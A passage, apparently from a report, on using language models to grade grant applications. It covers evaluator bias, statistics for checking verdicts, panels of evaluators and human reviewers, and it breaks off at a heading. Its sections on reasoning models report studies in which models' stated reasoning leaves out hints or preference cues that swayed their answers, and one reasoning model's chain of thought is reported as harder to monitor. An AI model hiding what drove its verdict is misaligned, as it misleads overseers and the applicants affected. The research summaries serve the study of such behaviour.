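A label can also change the reasons without changing the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave evaluators two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software. The evaluators compared the summaries without labels, with correct labels and with the labels swapped. When the verdict stayed the same, the researchers measured whether the wording of the reasons had moved towards the qualities that people associate with the label. Both verdicts and reasons often followed the labels. If an evaluator praises a summary's fluency only when the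 summary is labelled "LLM", its reasons are based partly on the label.

### Reasoning models and hints

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models that reason before answering are more likely to disclose what influences their answers. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark favouring one option, and examined cases where the hint had changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that included it.

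Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases. The measured rate also depends on how responses are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small gaps between models or studies mean little.

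A keyword search found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, if the officer's screen shows only the answer, she will usually see no acknowledgement of the hint.

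Unlike in these tests, much of the material in an evaluation pipeline reaches the model through software that retrieves files, emails or earlier decisions. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when such material reveals someone's preference. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in a file returned by a software tool, and it either stated the preference or implied it.

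The researchers then counted how often an answer followed the preference without any record in the reasoning of a decision to do so:

share of unrecorded cases = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a record)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference with no record of the decision. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when it came through a tool, where the drop ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

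For the fund, the equivalent would be an old email in which a trustee complains about youth projects. If the software retrieves it along with a youth club's application, the model may mark the club down, and the trustee is less likely to appear in its reasoning than if she had put her view in the prompt. The experiment used opinion questions rather than grading, and another language model decided what counted as a record, so the size of the effect in a real pipeline could be quite different.

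*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to all tests of this kind, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a councillor's praise might lead a model to examine the tool library's plan more closely and find a real strength. The reasoning would then be correct that this strength supported the verdict, even though it never mentions the praise. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence. These are good reasons not to treat the acknowledgement rate as a complete measure of faithfulness. Leaving out the praise still matters to the fund, because applicants without a councillor's praise did not get the closer look.

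Incomplete reasoning can still help a monitor catch serious misbehaviour, a point Young credits to Baker and colleagues. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### When a document contradicts what the model knows

An application for a first-aid course might include a confident but mistaken account of how to treat burns. A model that has learned the correct treatment could still accept the account and praise the plan. The officer would want to know that the application contradicts what the model learned, whether or not the model accepted the account.

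Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, studied whether models disclose such conflicts. They chose questions in health, psychology and economics that five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could reliably answer correctly. For each question, they generated a document supporting a wrong answer and gave it to the models along with the question. Each model had to write a justification of two to four sentences before its answer. The researchers also included questions from two existing test sets.

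Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses pointed it out. On most of the question sets, the models adopted the document's answer more than half the time. The psychology documents misled them most and drew the fewest objections. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro noted the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, while Claude Sonnet 5 noted it more often in the justification.

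In a second experiment, the models performed more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the false document. They pointed out nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The models rated plausibility themselves, so experts might have ranked the documents differently. If the pattern holds, though, the disclosures mostly concern mistakes that the officer could have spotted herself.

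### Do the reasons help readers catch mistakes?

Reasons could help a reader even if they didn't produce the verdict, because a bad argument may be a sign of a bad verdict. They do help if people who see them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who don't.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a model whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Adding clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers but reduced it on incorrect ones. Participants also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

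Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people a short profile of a student or an adult, with a model's prediction of whether the student had passed a course or the adult earned above a certain income. Some participants also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations led people to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change the accuracy of their decisions.

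Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation by having participants judge whether a model had correctly solved eight science and maths problems that were mostly too hard for them. Half of the solutions were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
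| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, while one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four points. These figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that both make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Arguments on both sides had the best effect on wrong answers, but with about 100 judgments in each cell, a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

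Participants most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of responses, against 56.5% for the full reasoning). But a different model had written that argument after seeing the answer, so it could not have described how the first model arrived at it.

Explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). On questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, people who saw a model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. The model alone scored 60%. People recovered from the model's wrong answers more often with explanations than with any other form of support, but still less than half the time.

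The tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, so she can find the flaws in a bad explanation. Kim and colleagues' sources helped for a similar reason. A student's profile does not contain the exam result, and even a careful reader cannot verify an explanation of why he failed. Grant applications fall between these two cases, since an officer can verify that a budget omits insurance but not that a plan "lacks ambition".

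### Can an unfaithful rationale still justify a verdict?

An appeal court can examine whether a judge's published reasons support the judgment without knowing what went through the judge's mind. If the argument is sound and the facts are right, the judgment stands. Defenders of automated rationales can likewise argue that what matters with the fund's model is whether its reasons justify the verdict, which anyone with the application and the rubric can judge.

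The defence works when a reader can check the evidence given for a verdict and the rubric makes that evidence decisive. Suppose the fund's rules exclude any project without public liability insurance, and the system's stated reason for rejecting an application is that it includes no policy. The officer can check the application for one. If the policy is missing, the rejection is correct, even if the model actually reacted to the applicant's spelling. If the policy is there, the rejection has lost its basis. This depends on someone checking, and nobody checked ChatGPT's rationales effectively when DOGE copied them into its lists of humanities grants.

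A fund can design the process to produce reasons of this kind. Tapwal and colleagues propose a procedure in which the model first writes notes on each criterion and cites the passages that support them. The software then locks the notes, and the model must score the text from the notes alone. They report that this made verdicts and reasons much less sensitive to labels. The procedure also gives the officer a list of passages to check. It doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a label visible while the model takes notes can still affect which passages it picks.

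The defence fails when the stated reason permits a verdict without requiring it. Most reasons for rejecting a grant are of this kind. A thin budget counts against a project, for example, but the assessor decides how much. An unstated factor can then affect the verdict by changing how much weight the model gives to a true statement. In the loan decisions, the model treated the same debt as grounds for rejecting one version of an application and as acceptable in the other. A reader who saw only one of the explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

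Suppose 400 applications have equally thin budgets and are otherwise similar in merit, but half are written in formal prose and half in informal. The model rejects 60 of the formal applications and 120 of the informal ones, and all 180 rationales cite the budget. An officer who checks each rationale against its application will confirm every time that the budget is thin. She will find the problem only if she compares the two groups and sees that the model rejected 30% of the formal applications and 60% of the informal ones. An applicant who appeals has even less evidence, because the stated reason is true of her application and she has not seen the applications that passed with equally thin budgets.

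## Checking verdicts in bulk

An officer who reads rationales one at a time cannot tell how often the evaluator is wrong. To find out, the fund has to compare many of the evaluator's verdicts with verdicts that people reached independently.

### Measuring agreement

The usual way to check an evaluator is to take a random sample of applications and count how often its verdicts match the assessors', which serve as reference labels. In the earlier test of the rubric's wording, a panel read 200 applications and passed 40. With the narrower wording, the model passed 34 of those 40 and rejected 144 of the other 160, so it agreed with the panel on 178 of the 200, or 89%. It wrongly rejected 15% of the applications the panel passed and wrongly passed 10% of those the panel rejected. The same error rates produced 300 wrongful rejections and 800 wrongful passes among the fund's 10,000 applications.

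Agreement of 89% sounds high, but a program that rejected everything would agree with the panel 80% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The evaluator passes 25% of applications and the panel passes 20%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass 5% of applications (0.25 × 0.20) and both would reject 60% (0.75 × 0.80), so they would agree on 65%. Kappa is (0.89 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.69. The program that rejects everything scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

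Kappa is also flawed, because it depends on the share of applications that deserve to pass. With the same error rates, the evaluator would score 0.75 if half of the applications met the standard and 0.41 if only 5% did. Two funds that compare their kappas could therefore conclude that one has a better evaluator when only their mix of applicants differs. Kappa also gives wrongful rejections and wrongful passes equal weight, though the trustees may consider one worse than the other.

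Reporting two rates separately is more informative. Sensitivity is the share of deserving applications that the evaluator passes, here 85%. Specificity is the share of undeserving applications that it rejects, here 90%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends also reporting their sum minus one, known as Youden's J. The fund's evaluator has a J of 0.75, whatever share of the applications is deserving. An evaluator that guessed would have a J of 0.

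### Correcting the total

The evaluator passes 25% of applications although only 20% deserve it. If the fund knows both error rates, it can work back to the true share. The pass rate is made up of deserving applications that the evaluator passed and others that it passed by mistake:

pass rate = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20

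Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and points out that the direction of the error depends on the true share. With the fund's error rates, the evaluator passes too many applications overall when fewer than 40% deserve to pass, and too few when more than 40% do. At exactly 40%, the pass rate is correct even though the evaluator rejects 600 deserving applications, because it also passes 600 undeserving ones.

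The fund doesn't know its error rates exactly, because it estimated them from 40 deserving applications and 160 others. Lee and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this uncertainty, and it produces a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 26% for the true share. Running the model on more applications would hardly narrow that range, since nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels.

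The correction also divides by J, so it magnifies small mistakes when the evaluator is weak. If the fund overestimated specificity by two percentage points, the corrected share would rise from 20% to 22% with its current evaluator, but to 27% with an evaluator whose sensitivity and specificity were both 60%.

A larger danger is measuring error rates on one group and using them to correct the results for another. Suppose that 20% of applications by professional bid-writers meet the standard, and 25% of those by volunteers. The evaluator has its usual error rates on the professionals' applications, so it passes 25% of them. On the volunteers' applications, it passes only 60% of those that meet the standard and 5% of those that don't, which is 19% overall. If the fund corrects both pass rates using the error rates it measured on the professionals, it gets 20% for the professionals and 12% for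 the volunteers. The volunteers' applications meet the standard more often but appear to meet it less often, and the correction widens this false gap from 6 percentage points to 8.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models answered questions from a standard test set, and other models marked the answers. On the biology questions, the evaluator Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when marking one model's answers and 0.38 when marking the other's. One comparison that reused error rates across the two models ranked the less accurate model higher, with apparent confidence. The corrections did relatively well in mathematics, where J was higher and differed less between the models. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each source before sharing error rates between them, but this removes much of the saving from sharing.

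Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. The fund can learn from it that at least 500 of its 2,500 passes are mistakes, which might help the trustees plan next year's budget. But they still can't tell which passes are mistakes, and the 300 applicants whom the evaluator wrongly rejected remain rejected.

### What a random sample misses

To find wrongful rejections, someone has to reread rejected applications. If the officer draws 100 of the 7,500 at random, she has a 98% chance of including at least one of the 300 mistakes, and on average she will include four. If she found four, the total could still plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 740.

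She is much less likely to discover that some of the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose 60 of the 300 applicants described their costs in everyday phrases such as "a couple of hundred quid for paint", and the evaluator treated them as having no budget. The chance that a random 100 includes none of the 60 is

(1 − 60 ÷ 7,500)^100 = 0.992^100 ≈ 0.45

The sample has a further 36% chance of including exactly one, which would probably look like an isolated slip. The officer has only about a 19% chance of seeing two or more, which would let her notice what they have in common. She would have to read about 365 rejections to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

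Sorting the rejections first greatly reduces the reading needed to find a pattern of mistakes. If software finds 750 rejected applications that give costs in everyday phrases, and the 60 mistakes are among them, the officer can read 50 of the 750 applications. She then has a less than 2% chance of finding none of the mistakes and a better than 90% chance of finding at least two. She can do the same for handwritten forms, long attachments or applications from one district. But someone has to suspect the right feature, so she still needs a random sample to find patterns that nobody has thought of and to estimate the overall error rate.

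Results also go out of date. In *Who judges the judges?*, a proposal for monitoring language models in use, Dussert (2026) uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system that passed an assessment once will keep meeting the same requirements. A system's behaviour can drift even if the model stays the same, because users change what they send. If applicants start drafting with chatbots, for instance, the error rates the fund measured on last year's applications may no longer apply. Rereading 25 rejections a week would catch such a change sooner than rereading 1,300 at the end of the year, for the same amount of work.

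### When people dispute the reference labels

All of these calculations treat the panel's label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume either that assessors agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. A majority vote is one such procedure, and it can make very different evaluators look the same.

Suppose three assessors read each of the 200 applications. They agree on 170 and split two to one on the other 30. The majority's verdict becomes the label. Two evaluators each match 89% of the labels, disagreeing with 22. The first disagrees on 18 split applications and 4 unanimous ones, while the second disagrees on 2 split applications and 20 unanimous ones. Most of the first evaluator's disagreements therefore match the verdict of an assessor who had a reasonable case, but the second gets nearly 12% of the clear applications wrong. The fund would see this difference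 if it reported agreement separately for split and unanimous applications.

The same assessor may also be outvoted each time. Perhaps she is the only one who lives on the estates the fund serves, and she regularly passes projects without a named organiser because she knows that neighbours there share the work. Once the fund merges the labels, her view disappears from the data. An evaluator that consistently applied her reading of "credible" would score badly, and designers might then adjust the prompt until the model stopped applying it. If the fund keeps every assessor's verdict with a sentence of reasons, the trustees can decide whether she is making mistakes or interpreting the standard differently. If she is interpreting it differently, they need to settle what the standard means, which they can't do with an agreement statistic.

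Labels are even less useful if the assessors saw the model's answer first. The participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment followed a model more often when its answers came with explanations, whether it was right or wrong, and assessors may do the same. Suppose the assessors would have disagreed with the evaluator on 22 of the 200 applications but accept its verdict on half of those. Agreement rises from 89% to 94.5%, and kappa from 0.69 to 0.85, without any improvement in the evaluator. Assessors labelling a validation sample should therefore finish their own verdicts before they see the model's, even though correcting its draft labels would be quicker.

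Even with good labels, an evaluator may lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure what it is supposed to measure. The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni et al., 2025) argues that enthusiasm for LLM evaluators has outpaced the study of their validity and reliability. It draws on measurement theory from the social sciences to challenge four common assumptions: that models can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they work at scale, and that they are cheap. The first assumption matters most here. High agreement may show that a model reproduces a panel's labels, but those labels could include a preference for polished prose. The assumption that models are cheap also looks weaker once a fund counts the hours its assessors spend labelling the sample.

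### Panels of evaluators

One common response to unreliable evaluators is to use several. Suppose three evaluators are each wrong on 15% of applications, and the fund takes the majority verdict. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same application is

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.06

The panel is therefore right 94% of the time, compared with 85% for each member. But language models learn from similar text, and their mistakes tend to overlap. Suppose each evaluator is still wrong about 15% of applications, but all three are wrong about the same 10% and make independent mistakes only on the rest. The majority is then right 89% of the time. Adding more evaluators with the same shared mistakes could never take accuracy above 90%.

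The same arithmetic applies to running one model several times. Repetition averages out random errors that vary between runs, but it does not correct mistakes the model makes every time, such as scoring informal prose too low.

Using models from different developers may reduce the overlap. Dussert reports that Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that a panel of smaller models from separate families matched human judgments better than one large model did, at about a seventh of the cost. Using different developers' models won't help if the mistake comes from the evidence they all receive. If the software cuts off every attachment after page eight, three models will all miss the budget on page nine and probably agree that there isn't one.

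An evaluator that could open the full attachment might avoid that mistake. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) review evaluators that can look for missing evidence, for example by retrieving documents or running software to see whether it works. Their definition requires at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies something specific or re-examines a judgment in light of what another check found. Voting and repeated scoring do not count. When they compared five of these systems on three sets of test questions, the gains over ordinary evaluators were uneven. The questions were mostly about which answer people preferred, so they may not have tested the ability to find evidence very well.

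A fund can also require its evaluators to be unanimous. The table shows what would happen to its 10,000 applications if it used three evaluators that had the same error rates as its present one and made mistakes independently.

| How the panel decides | Deserving applications rejected (of 2,000) | Other applications passed (of 8,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 300 | 800 |
| Majority of three | 122 | 224 |
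| Pass only if all three pass | 772 | 8 |
| Reject only if all three reject | 7 | 2,168 |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates one kind of mistake but greatly increases the other. Requiring all three to pass an application would suit a fund worried about wasting money. A fund more worried about turning away deserving applicants could require all three to reject an application, but would then need another way to sort through the 2,168 extra passes.

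Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested panels of models that accepted computer code only if every member approved it. Six models wrote database queries for 82 tasks, and every possible panel drawn from those six judged the resulting 492 queries. The researchers determined which queries were correct by running them on ten test databases.

The best single evaluators had a J just below 0.4. Some evaluators accepted almost every correct query but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best panels of two or three accepted nearly all the correct queries and slightly under 60% of the incorrect ones, so J rose only a little. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer incorrect queries, but they also rejected more correct ones. The choice of members mattered as well as the number, and adding a weak model often made a panel worse. One model was no better than chance at judging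 its own queries.

Ullah and Serwadda recommend small unanimous panels of strong models, but the small gains in J suggest that much of the benefit came from stricter decisions rather than better ones. Overlapping mistakes may partly explain this. Three evaluators that each accepted 60% of incorrect queries would unanimously accept only 22% if their mistakes were independent. The researchers acknowledge that mistakes can be correlated but did not measure the correlation or compare unanimity with majority voting. They also had a correct answer for every query, which a fund assessing "credible plans" does not have.

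### Several estimates from one answer

A cheaper alternative to a panel is to ask one model for several estimates in a single answer and average them. Studies have found that averaging several guesses by the same person can improve accuracy. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) investigated whether this also works for models. In one format, the model gave five probabilities and a weight for each, and software computed the weighted average.

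Jhang found little evidence of a benefit. In the first stage of the study, Jhang preregistered 45 predictions, and the effect went in the predicted direction for 11 of them. Only one effect was larger than the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. A later experiment used probability questions whose correct answers can be calculated. Asking the model for weights as well as estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Nearly all of this increase came from asking for the weights, because once the model had given them, using them in the average instead of ignoring them changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

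This may be partly because the estimates are not independent. The model writes them in sequence, so each new estimate starts from text that includes the earlier ones. Jhang's tasks involved estimating probabilities and quantities, and grading an application might work differently. A fund wanting to use the method would have to test it on its own cases, and for repeated opinions it would do better to run the model separately each time.

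### Referring doubtful cases

Disagreement among evaluators can also help a fund decide which applications a person should read. The fund accepts the verdict when all three evaluators agree and sends the other applications to the officer. How well this works again depends on whether the evaluators make the same mistakes. The table continues the example of three evaluators that are each wrong on 15% of 10,000 applications.

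| | Applications referred to the officer | Wrong verdicts on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes independent | 3,825 | 34 |
| Ten of the fifteen points shared | 1,417 | about 1,000 |

In the second row, about 1,000 wrong verdicts never reach the officer. The row still looks attractive to a busy fund, because the evaluators rarely disagree and she has much less to read. Reading only the disagreements can catch only the mistakes that the evaluators do not share, so she should also reread a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

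Dussert proposes this kind of referral for checking whether a chatbot's answers comply with European regulations. Evaluators would specialise in different requirements, and disagreement above a set level would mark a grey area for a person to decide. Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement identifies such areas. On 49 labelled cases, the four small models in the study agreed with the reference labels 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and reordering the questions lowered one model's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. With evaluators this weak, disagreement may only mean that one of them misjudged an easy case.

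Other systems refer a case when a single evaluator's confidence is low. Dussert describes a design by Jung and colleagues (2025) that starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one if the first model's confidence is low. For the fund, this could mean referring any application whose expected score is close to the pass mark. The fund would first need to check on labelled applications that low-confidence verdicts are wrong more often, because a model that misses the budget on page nine may still give high confidence that there is none.

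A second model can also review the first one's verdict and rationale, which Silva and colleagues call "meta-judging". In one study they survey, several models scored existing verdicts and the researchers kept only those that scored above a threshold. Precision (the share of kept verdicts that were correct) rose by more than 15% on one benchmark. Part of such a gain comes from setting hard cases aside, and in a grants programme someone still has to decide those. In another study, meta-judging only modestly reduced the effect of presentation order and was otherwise about as consistent as a single evaluator. The survey lists shared biases among the remaining problems, so adding another layer of models can reproduce the overlap that limits panels.

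### Is a good track record enough?

Suppose the fund does all of this and finds that its evaluator is reliable. Some philosophers think this could justify trusting the verdicts even if nobody can explain how the model reaches them. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) develops a version of this view called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs. People trust microscopes in a similar way. Most users don't calculate the path of the light, but they know that the maker applied the laws of optics and that other scientists can check what they see.

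Durán does not think high accuracy is enough. He discusses a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals in about 1,850 identity photos. It scored 0.954 on the AUC measure, where guessing would score 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photos. But whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge links criminality to the shape of a face. Durán concludes that the network's verdicts did not justify believing that a particular person was a criminal.

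He therefore judges reliability by a system's technical performance, including accuracy and testing on new data, by whether experts built relevant knowledge into it, and by whether a wider community has examined and accepted it. He adds that reliability can be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgments in South Korea and Denmark.

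*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) supports part of this position in a reply to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that scientists cannot rationally trust a classification unless someone can explain the criteria behind it. Like Zerilli and colleagues, Peters answers that human minds are opaque too, so this demand would also rule out trusting scientists. However, he denies that reliability is enough. One of his five conditions for trusting an opaque system in science is that its explanations be understandable and sufficiently faithful to how it works. Many LLM evaluators would have difficulty meeting that condition, because rationales often leave out what influenced a verdict.

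Computational reliabilism is harder to apply to grants than to microscopes. It defines a reliable process as one that produces true outputs, but the fund can check "deserving" verdicts only against its assessors' labels. When assessors disagree about an application, there may be no true answer for the evaluator to find. The view works best for clear cases, where it gives the fund a good reason to use a well-tested evaluator instead of a badly tested one or tired assessors with a worse record.

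An applicant who thinks the evaluator got her case wrong needs more than an overall accuracy rate. The fund could truthfully tell her that 96% of its rejections are correct, but it could say the same to each of the 300 applicants it wrongly rejected. Legal philosophers discuss a similar problem using a hypothetical case in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, and the figure would be the same if he were the one who stood aside. Most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis alone.

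The philosopher David Enoch and colleagues reply that accuracy should still come first. If people had to choose a court system for their children, they would want the one less likely to convict the innocent, even if its evidence were less satisfying. Applicants might likewise prefer an accurate evaluator to a panel that gives thoughtful reasons but makes more mistakes. This is a strong argument for choosing the more accurate procedure, but the fund should still look at evidence that the procedure missed.

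An evaluator's verdict also differs as evidence from the 99% figure, because the model has processed this applicant's own text. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (2023) argues that probabilities from software are sometimes more than bare statistics and can meet a legal standard of proof. At the fund, the verdict reflects something about her application if adding a missing budget would have changed it. But if the model rejected her because applications with similar wording usually fail, she is much closer to the prisoner's position. The evaluator's overall accuracy cannot show which happened.

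In its summary of an earlier paper on medical AI by Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that trusting an output may not be enough to justify acting on it. The officer may reasonably believe that a rejected application probably falls short and still have no reason to refuse the applicant's request to check it.

Her objection may also change which statistics are relevant, for example if she points out that her budget is on page nine. Of the 7,500 rejections, 500 had attachments longer than eight pages, and these include 150 of the 300 mistakes. A rejection of an application like hers therefore has a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with 4% for rejections overall. Durán's point that reliability can be local applies within a single grants programme as well as between countries. Once the applicant has identified the overlooked page, even a reliabilist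 has good reason to read page nine instead of relying on the overall record.

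## The human reviewer

The grants officer is the person most likely to read page nine before the rejection letter goes out. Many organisations rely on someone in her position as their main safeguard. *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. How much this protects applicants depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong verdicts from right ones.

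### Finding 300 mistakes among 7,500 rejections

Suppose the officer rereads all 7,500 rejections without knowing which 300 are wrong. She recognises half of the mistakes, but she also reverses 5% of the 7,200 correct rejections, because some weak applications look promising on a second reading. She makes 150 corrections and 360 new errors, so the fund ends up with 510 wrong verdicts instead of 300. At ten minutes a case, the work takes 1,250 hours, or about eight months of full-time reading.

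A 5% error rate does this much damage because correct rejections outnumber mistaken rejections by 24 to one. Her review reduces the number of errors only if the share of mistaken rejections she catches is more than 24 times the share of correct rejections she reverses. If she catches half of the mistaken ones, she must reverse less than about 2% of the correct ones.

Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart and how much evidence she demands before she acts. The officer can demand more evidence without getting any better at telling good applications from bad. The table shows what would happen if she did only that. It uses the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that her impressions of deserving and undeserving applications follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

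| When she reverses a rejection | Mistakes corrected (of 300) | Correct rejections reversed (of 7,200) |
|---|---|---|
| Only when almost certain | 40 | 21 |
| When fairly sure | 74 | 72 |
| As in the example above | 150 | 360 |
| Whenever she has a doubt | 237 | 1,440 |

If the fund counts every error equally, the top row is about the best she can do, and the fund makes 19 fewer errors after she spends 1,250 hours reading. If the trustees think turning away a deserving applicant is three times as bad as funding an undeserving one, 150 corrections are worth more than 360 new errors. But to greatly reduce both kinds of error, she has to get better at telling deserving applicants from undeserving ones, and for that she usually needs time, skill or information that the model did not have.

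### What the reviewer can change

People often say that an automated process has a "human in the loop" if it involves a person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements that this phrase can cover.

In "trivial monitoring", the person can stop the process but cannot otherwise affect its result. The officer might, for example, be able to hold back a batch of letters but not change a verdict. In "endpoint action", the software does its work and then prompts the person for one answer, which is the result. The officer does this if she sees a recommendation and chooses between pass and reject. In "involved interaction", the software prompts her for input several times along the way. It might prompt her to decide whether families who share a language but live across the city count as a neighbourhood, use her answer to assess the application,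 and then prompt her to decide whether to search the appendix for a missing budget.

The classification depends on whether the software includes any "real queries", meaning questions whose answers can change which outcomes are possible. A box marked "I disagree" is not a real query if the letter goes out whether or not the box is ticked. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, the acting chair asked DOGE to spare some projects, but in practice his request changed nothing.

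Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person contributes knowledge before the verdict and each question reveals something about what the software is doing. They base this on a theoretical model rather than an experiment, and acknowledge that the model leaves out some limits of real people. Five questions about each of 10,000 applications would give the officer 50,000 questions to answer. Most organisations choose something closer to endpoint action, which is also what most experiments on human review test.

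### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where experts can agree on a right answer in advance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

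| Radiologists' experience | Usual share of correct ratings | Share correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The review warns against applying the exact figures to hospitals, partly because the suggestions did not come from a real system.

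Training in how language models work may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

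Reviewers scored the quality of each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group offered unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group offered altered ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the three cases with errors account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Some physicians may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

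Every physician in the trial had access to a model, so the results do not show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that suggests it can be. Incorrect recommendations lowered their accuracy to well below what they achieved without help.

### Advice that favours one group

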